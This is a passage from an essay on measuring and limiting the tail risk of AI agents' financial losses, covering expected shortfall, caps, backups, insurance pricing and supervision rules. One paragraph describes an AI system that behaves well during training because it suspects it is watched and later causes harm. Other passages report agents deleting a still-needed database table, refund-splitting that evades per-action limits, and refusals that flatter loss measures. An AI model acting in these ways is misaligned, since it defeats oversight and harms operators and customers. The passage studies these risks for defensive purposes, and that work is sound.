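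Most of this work concerns text rather than actions. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* does plot the tail for steps in agents' workflows, but it uses risk scores instead of measured losses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the agent to make its tail risk easier to forecast.

### Controlling the tail without assuming its shape

Chen and colleagues' method for limiting toxic text does not require a curve for the tail. The method discards any answer whose automatic score is above a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the researchers try each possible value and take the worst human rating among the remaining answers to each test prompt. They calculate the VaR or CVaR of these ratings and add a margin for sampling error. They then choose the highest cutoff at which the result is within the limit both there and at every lower cutoff.

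The true VaR or CVaR then stays within the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, no matter how poor the automatic scorer is. With a poor scorer, the model has to generate more candidates before one passes. The method stayed within its limits on held-out prompts, but Chen and colleagues tested only levels of 50%, 75% and 90% and used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters.

The guarantee requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The main version also assumes a large sample and ratings that vary continuously up to a known maximum, which does not fit the retailer's agents. If 1,000 runs of Agent C include no destroyed database, the same calculation gives an upper bound of no more than about $150 for its 99% ES. The true ES is $10,099, so a bound with 95% nominal confidence would be too low in about nine tests out of ten.

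Chen and colleagues also describe two more cautious versions that are valid for samples of any size. The simpler one uses a limit on how far the observed distribution can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the share of runs below any given loss is within

√(log 40 / (2n))

of the share in the test. For fewer than about 18,000 runs, this margin is more than 1%, so the whole of the worst 1% could consist of maximum losses. The upper bound on C's 99% ES is then simply $1,000,000. Even after a million runs, it would be at least $136,000. The other version gives tighter bounds for extreme losses but is still cautious.

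VaR is much easier to bound than ES. With 95% confidence, the largest loss in 299 runs is at least as large as the 99% VaR, because the chance that all 299 runs fall below it is at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%. This works even if losses have no maximum, whereas an upper bound on ES that makes no assumption about the shape of the tail always needs one, because runs too rare to appear in the test could cause losses of any size. Caps on what an agent can do can provide that maximum, so they are useful in testing as well as in deployment.

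### Failures too rare to find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internal structure instead of from samples of its behaviour, so researchers wouldn't need to find an example of the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), which is far too low for any test to measure.

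The answer depends heavily on whether the features are independent. If the same 1% of inputs activates all 20 features, the probability is 1%. The center gives a simple example of how its own approach can fail in this way. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results match. They always do, but a method that models the network one layer at a time treats them as unrelated and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

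The center's main concern is an AI system that behaves well during training because it suspects it is being trained, and causes harm later. Searching for failures might never expose such a system. But the system might occasionally misjudge its situation. Its probability of a catastrophic action during training would then be small, though still much higher than a harmless system's, and even a rough estimate of that probability could reveal the difference.

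This is a research proposal, so operators cannot use it as a tool. The center reports that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. The proposal also assumes a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and the center does not know how to build one that works reliably against a system more capable than the detector. The retailer's detector is easier to build because a program can check whether the database still exists.

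### Costs, tasks and behaviour outside the test

These methods estimate the probability of an event or the tail of a score, but not the cost of each event. The retailer still has to price the database. If it knows the disaster rate and the price each only to within a factor of ten, the database's contribution to Agent C's expected loss could be anywhere from $1 to $10,000 per run.

They also do not supply the right mix of tasks. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective, and found that the estimated probability of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%. The researchers also accurately forecast the worst case for unseen queries, but they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every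 request would therefore have appeared in both sets in different words, which made the task easier than forecasting for new kinds of request.

*SCARCE* lets the analyst set the share of users who are attackers, which makes part of the task mix explicit. If attackers made Agent C destroy the database in 1% of their runs, and no other users did, the overall rate would be 1 in 10,000 with 1% attackers and 1 in 1,000 with 10%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would make past queries a poor guide to future ones.

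An agent may also behave differently in use than in testing, even if the tasks are the same and the agent is not deceptive. For example, a simulated payment service may return different error messages from the real one, or the provider may update the model after the test. In either case, 30,000 clean runs would be weak evidence about the agent the retailer uses.

Runs in deployment avoid most of these problems, because the tasks, behaviour and costs are real. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts as a deployment proceeds, which would also show whether the tail follows the expected line. But at 10,000 runs a year, the retailer would need three years without a disaster to exclude a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000, and Agent C would destroy the database three times on average in that period.

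## Choosing a measure for a deployment

The right measure depends on how much money the operator can afford to lose, how many runs it makes and how much it can learn about the tail.

### When an average is enough

An operator is risk-neutral if it has no preference between a certain loss and a gamble with the same expected loss. Risk neutrality makes sense for many small, independent losses. Over 10,000 runs a year, Agent A loses $100,000 on average, and the total typically varies by only $3,000. An insurer that charged 20% more than the expected loss would charge $120,000 to cover these losses, so the retailer would pay an extra $20,000 a year to avoid a variation of $3,000.

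Even a cautious retailer should not choose Agent A just for its lower tail risk. A's yearly 99% expected shortfall (ES) is $8,000 lower than Agent B's, but A costs $31,000 more in an average year. A common model of caution values wealth by its logarithm, so losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. Under this model, removing a small uncertainty is worth about the variance of the loss divided by twice the retailer's wealth. For a retailer with $2 million, that is about $2 a year for A and $63 for B, far less than the extra $31,000. A tail measure can therefore mislead such a retailer.

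### When the reserve can run out

The argument changes if a few losses can use up the operator's money. A retailer with $2 million that uses Agent C for 10,000 runs a year has a 26% chance of two or more losses of $1 million in that year. Expected loss already rules out C when each run saves $12. If each run saves $150, however, C gains an average of $49 per run, or about $490,000 a year, and a risk-neutral retailer would use it.

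Ruin theory, a branch of insurance mathematics, gives the probability that such a retailer will ever run out of money. If the retailer keeps everything it saves, that probability is about 17% when it starts with $2 million and under 2% when it starts with $5 million. The expected gain is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference in risk. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of such retailers might still want all of them to use C, because the gains of most would cover the failures of a few. Those gains would not protect the staff, suppliers and customers of a retailer that failed.

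### When nobody can estimate the tail

Both arguments so far assume that the operator knows the probabilities. If a $1 million disaster has a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the yearly 99% ES is about $1 million or more. At 10,000 runs a year, a 1% yearly chance is about one in a million per run. By the rule of three, the operator would need 3 million runs without a disaster to rule out such a rate, or 300 years of the retailer's work. By contrast, the operator can check in a few minutes that a payment service refuses transfers above $1,000.

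This is the best argument for caps, but a cap alone doesn't show that an agent is worth using, because losses within the limit can still add up.

### Losses that the operator does not bear

A company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss can be far below the total expected loss. Suppose Agent C leaks the customer database instead of destroying it, and the $1 million is compensation owed to customers. If customers can claim only $150,000 from the retailer, it expects to pay about $98,000 a year and saves $120,000. C looks profitable to the retailer, although it leaves other people with losses of about $911,000 a year. A tail measure of the retailer's own losses doesn't correct this, because it can't exceed $150,000. The operator should therefore count other people's losses as well as its own.

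Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance can help, because a premium that reflects the risk makes the operator pay the expected loss in advance. It has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against claims it could never pay. For Agent C, the premium would be at least $1 million a year, and the retailer would stop using the agent. The paper cites strong evidence of the problem in environmental liability, but notes that theoretical results conflict on whether to require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

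Insurance has limits too. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, with strain, with catastrophes that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider larger ones, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, almost uninsurable by private markets.

### A rule that combines all three

An operator can use each measure for the job it does best. It first caps every action that it can cap at a reasonable cost. Among the remaining options, it then chooses the one that will

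maximise E[benefit − loss], subject to ES(yearly loss) ≤ K,

where K is the most it accepts as an average over its worst years. The tail is a constraint here, much as Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average score.

Suppose the retailer saves $12 per run, makes 10,000 runs a year and sets K at $250,000 for the 99% level. The table includes two versions of Agent C with a backup that costs $1,000 to restore, and excludes the cost of keeping the backup.

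| Option | Average gain per year | 99% ES of the yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $108,000 |
| B | $51,000 | $116,000 |
| C, no backup | −$890,000 | $4.4 million |
| C, backup fails 1 time in 100 | $99,000 | about $1 million |
| C, backup fails 1 time in 1,000 | $108,000 | about $114,000 |
| D | $115,000 | $74,000 |

The rule selects D. If D is not for sale, it selects C with the better backup, although C without a backup is by far the worst option. C with the weaker backup fails the test, even though it would gain almost twice as much as B.

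A limit on average loss could not exclude C with the weaker backup without also excluding A and B, which pose no threat to the retailer's survival, because C's expected loss with that backup is only $2.09 per run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* similarly argues for its tail budget on the grounds that a limit on average cost strict enough to catch rare disasters may also block ordinary work.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding how closely people should supervise an agent. The method looks for the cheapest way to divide work between agent and reviewers that meets a reliability target and, optionally, a limit on a tail measure such as CVaR. If no arrangement passes, the evidence does not support deployment. The method tests the chosen arrangement on new cases, because the best of many candidates often looks better than it is.

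Researchers, mainly at Scale AI, compared how much human review two agents needed on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4, though slightly more accurate, would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits. The target still measures only how often errors occur, so the comparison does not show which agent makes the more harmful mistakes.

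### When the expected loss is infinite or unknown

If a fitted curve gives an infinite expected loss, the rule rejects the agent, but it cannot rank two such agents. A cap makes the expected loss and ES finite. Suppose one run in 1,000 loses at least $1,000, these losses follow a power law, and all other runs lose nothing:

| Largest possible loss | Expected loss per run, index 1 | Expected loss per run, index 0.5 |
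|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $3.30 | $5.32 |
| $1 million | $7.91 | $62.25 |
| $1 billion | $14.82 | $1,999 |
| no limit | infinite | infinite |

With a cap of $10,000, an agent that saves $12 per run is worth using under either index, so the retailer doesn't need to know which is right. With a cap of $1 million, the decision depends on the index. Even if the index is 1, the yearly 99% ES is over $1 million, so the agent fails the retailer's limit although it gains money on average.

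If the retailer knows only that n test runs were clean, the rule of three and a cap of M together limit the expected loss to about 3M/n. If each run brings a benefit of b and ordinary errors cost little, the agent pays for itself as long as

M ≤ b · n / 3.

With a benefit of $12, the cap can be $4,000 after 1,000 clean runs and $40,000 after 10,000. An operator can therefore start with a low cap and raise it gradually. But an agent with more authority may fail in ways that the earlier runs could not have revealed.

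### Setting the level and the limit

The limit K is the most the operator could lose in a very bad year and still pay its staff, suppliers and injured customers. The operator should set K from its finances, because it can't be determined from test results.

The ES level determines how much rare disasters count. With the weaker backup, Agent C permanently loses the database about once in 100 years. Its yearly ES is about $113,000 at the 90% level and about $1 million at the 99% level, so it meets the $250,000 limit at 90% but not at 99%. A retailer that wants protection against a once-in-a-century loss needs a level of at least 99%. At 99.9%, events that happen once in 1,000 years matter too, but nobody can estimate their frequency from test runs, so a cap is more useful for those events than a higher level.

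The operator should fix both numbers before seeing any results. The ranking of A and B reverses at a level of 93.1% for single runs, so a vendor who could choose the level after seeing the results could often choose the winner.

A yearly ES limit works for deciding whether to deploy an agent, but not for deciding whether to allow its next action. The reason is time inconsistency, a problem also raised in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Caps and fixed budgets are safer for controlling individual actions.

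### Pricing tail risk from an agent's actions

An insurer can charge for tail risk instead of limiting it. Xu and colleagues call their method trace-economic underwriting, and its premium is

(1 + θ) · E[L] + λ · CVaR₉₅(L),

where θ is a markup on the expected loss and λ is the price of each dollar of tail risk. Using the agent is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and whatever risk remains.

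To estimate the loss, the method scores each action from how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is and similar features. An action that changes nothing scores zero. The risk of the whole run is

0.60 × mean + 0.40 × CVaR₈₀

of these scores. The second term keeps a long series of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous step. But this tail is a tail of actions within one run, so it doesn't measure how much money the worst runs lose.

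In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some code and then runs a migration that changes a live database. Of its ten actions, the code edit scores 0.081, the migration scores 0.621 and the others score zero. The paper uses 0.621 as the CVaR, which gives a run score of 0.290, a 22% chance of failure and a premium of $12,324. However, the worst 20% of ten actions are two actions, whose average score of 0.351 gives a 13% chance of failure. At the moment of the migration, the chance would be 14%, just under the paper's example threshold of 15% for intervening, so the way CVaR is calculated determines whether the control acts.

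Xu and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers assigned dollar losses by rule and calculated what each control would have prevented, without intervening in any run. Reviewing 18.8% of the runs would have reduced CVaR₉₅ by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler control that stopped every use of certain tools would have intervened in 25.7% of runs and left CVaR₉₅ at $5,018. The premium alone would not have changed CVaR₉₅, because insurance moves a loss without preventing it. In a separate check on 5,000 runs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

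In a simulated market, the tail charge with λ = 1 raised the solvency rate (how often premiums covered claims and costs) from 4.5% to 79.8%. The higher premiums also drove customers away. These results support charging for the tail as well as the average, but they don't establish the right price.

### How much authority a reserve buys

The Authority Frontier is a curve that shows what share of an agent's requested authority Chen's reserve-based control releases at each budget, with riskier actions counting for more. In a simulator with five customer-service cases, the results were as follows:

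| Budget | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A fixed cap on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287. The budget of 700 released slightly more, with about half the average loss. This result depends on five invented cases and their assumed costs.

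The curve was much steeper for databases. Chen recorded what three language models proposed to do in 360 runs and replayed the proposals under different budgets. Up to a budget of 6,250, no run destroyed anything. At 6,500, the destructive action fit within the budget and occurred in 53% of runs, which raised the average loss from $227 to $947. An operator that increases such a budget in small steps may see no warning before the first disaster.

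The live database experiment measured agents' behaviour directly. When the budget allowed agents to delete a table that the business still needed, two OpenAI models each deleted it in all five trials, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. Five trials per model are too few for a reliable comparison, and the table's dollar value was again an assumption.

### How operators and vendors can game a measure

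Any measure that affects payment or approval gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the agent. VaR is the easiest to exploit. Suppose the retailer pays the vendor a bonus if the agent's 99% VaR is $0. The agent loses $100 in 2% of its runs, so its VaR is $100. The vendor could make it decide doubtful refunds in batches, so that it loses $1,000 in 0.2% of runs instead. VaR would fall to $0, so the vendor would get the bonus. But the expected loss would still be $2 per run, and ES would double from $100 to $200.

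A limit on single actions invites the opposite trick, which is to divide a large loss into small ones. In Chen's tests, a refund of $500 required a reserve of 675 and exceeded a budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons required no reserve at all, because each was within the limit for small payments. Chen's remedy is to add up the payments to one customer over a period before calculating the reserve:

1.5 × (total − $50).

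Ten coupons then require the same 675 as the single refund, and the control checks the whole set before releasing any of them. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) extends this to operators that spread losses across several accounts. The proof assumes the insurer can tell which accounts belong to the same operator, which may be the hardest part in practice.

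Refusing work improves every measure of loss, because an idle agent incurs no losses. Technical faults can also make an agent look safe. In one of Chen's experiments, about 36% of the actions the model Kimi-K2.5 proposed were in an invalid format, so the control never evaluated them. A contract that counted these as safe outcomes would reward an unreliable agent. Chen proves that such failures benefit the operator if the average charge for an action exceeds its value plus the cost of failing, and that a large enough fee per failure removes the incentive. This condition is narrow, because an operator would often do better not to attempt actions that cost more than they are worth.

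Penalizing refusals helps but may not stop a measure from favoring an overly restrictive control. Chen's refund simulator counts the loss from wrongly denying a customer, since otherwise the best control would block everything. Its average loss is still lowest at the smallest budgets, where the control releases only a fifth of the authority. The combined rule avoids this problem because it also counts the $12 of savings that the retailer gives up each time its agent refuses a run. The retailer must then count savings only for work that the agent has completed correctly.

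### Records that turn incidents into rates

Reliability engineers have long had to estimate machine failure rates from incomplete records. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply these engineers' methods to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They call mean task success the least informative form of evidence because it doesn't show how severe failures are, whether they occur together or how much the system was used. Like Rabanser and colleagues, they offer the product of probability and severity as a simple measure of risk, but they add that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic.

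Their main practical demand is a record of exposure, meaning how much work the system did while the failures occurred. They illustrate this with Californian tests of self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019, counting each time a car left autonomous mode:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
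| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Similarly, a list of databases that agents have deleted cannot show how often agents delete databases, because it leaves out exposure, which for agents could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of field records that includes both agents' failures and their exposure.

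They also insist that evidence applies only to the configuration that produced it, so a new model, prompt or tool requires new tests. They would require human confirmation for irreversible actions until controls have been shown to work in real use. This is consistent with raising caps gradually, as described above, but adds the condition that the clean runs should come from real use.

### Refunds in customer support

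Suppose a support agent handles 100,000 requests a year and can refund at most $200 at a time. If it wrongly refunds an average of $60 in 2% of requests, it loses $120,000 a year. The refund cap limits the loss from any single run, and errors are common enough that about 5,000 runs can estimate the error rate to within roughly 10% of its true value. Expected loss is therefore the main measure, and it includes the cost of wrongly refusing customers.

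The main danger is the same error repeated many times. If customers share a phrase that always produces a refund, 5,000 of them could take $1 million before anyone notices. The tail measure should therefore use the total loss over the time it takes to detect a problem. If ordinary refunds total about $16,000 a day, a daily limit of $25,000 leaves room for normal work and caps the loss from a trick that goes unnoticed for a week at $175,000.

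The operator needs a daily count of refunds and a random sample of real requests in which staff have worked out how much each error cost. It should also test whether the agent can get around the limit by splitting refunds, issuing coupons or using a second account.

### A coding agent with production access

Most of a coding agent's steps are harmless, but a few can destroy a company's data. Xu and colleagues cite incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which single tool calls deleted production databases or a user's entire home directory. Nobody knows the shape of the tail, but losses could reach the value of everything the agent can alter. The run is the right unit for measuring risk when setting permissions, because damage can build up over several steps, and the year is the right unit when setting the financial limit.

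The operator here should first cap the possible loss by denying the agent permission to delete live data and keeping backups that the agent's account cannot touch. The risk estimate then has to include the chance that the backup fails. If a company restores its backup successfully every week for a year, those 52 tests rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Suppose its data is worth $20 million and the agent has a 10% chance each year of destroying it. A backup that fails 6% of the time leaves a 0.6% chance of permanent loss, which adds $12 million to the yearly 99% ES. A second, independent backup with the same failure rate reduces that to $720,000.

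The success rate on coding benchmarks helps estimate the agent's benefit but gives almost no information about the risk that it deletes live data. Assessing that risk requires a record of restore tests, an inspection of the agent's permissions, and attempts to make it delete data in a copy of the live system. Leaks of passwords or customer data need separate controls.

### A payments agent

A payments agent can lose all the money it has access to. Its mistakes may be as rare as Agent D's, but fraudsters can make them more common by sending false invoices. A low error rate on ordinary invoices is therefore weak evidence that the tail risk is low.

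Human review of every payment would be expensive. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $220 for customers in finance, while preventing all of D's errors would save only $0.50 per run. Limiting the money the agent can access is cheaper. If the agent pays from a separate account that holds $100,000, and a person refills it only after checking the previous payments, the agent can lose at most $100,000 between checks. Two such losses in a year would still be within the retailer's limit of $250,000.

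The cap applies to each period between checks, and the yearly expected shortfall limit determines how many emptied accounts the operator can tolerate. Expected loss is still useful for comparing agents and deciding which unusual payments to review. A $220 review of a $50,000 payment is worthwhile only if the chance of a preventable error is above 0.44%.

The operator needs the number and value of attempted payments, the errors that people caught before the money left, and the results of tests with forged invoices. Published data is of little help so far. Only 41 of the 1,000 recorded runs in Xu and colleagues' study belonged to their finance profile, and those runs came from coding tasks.
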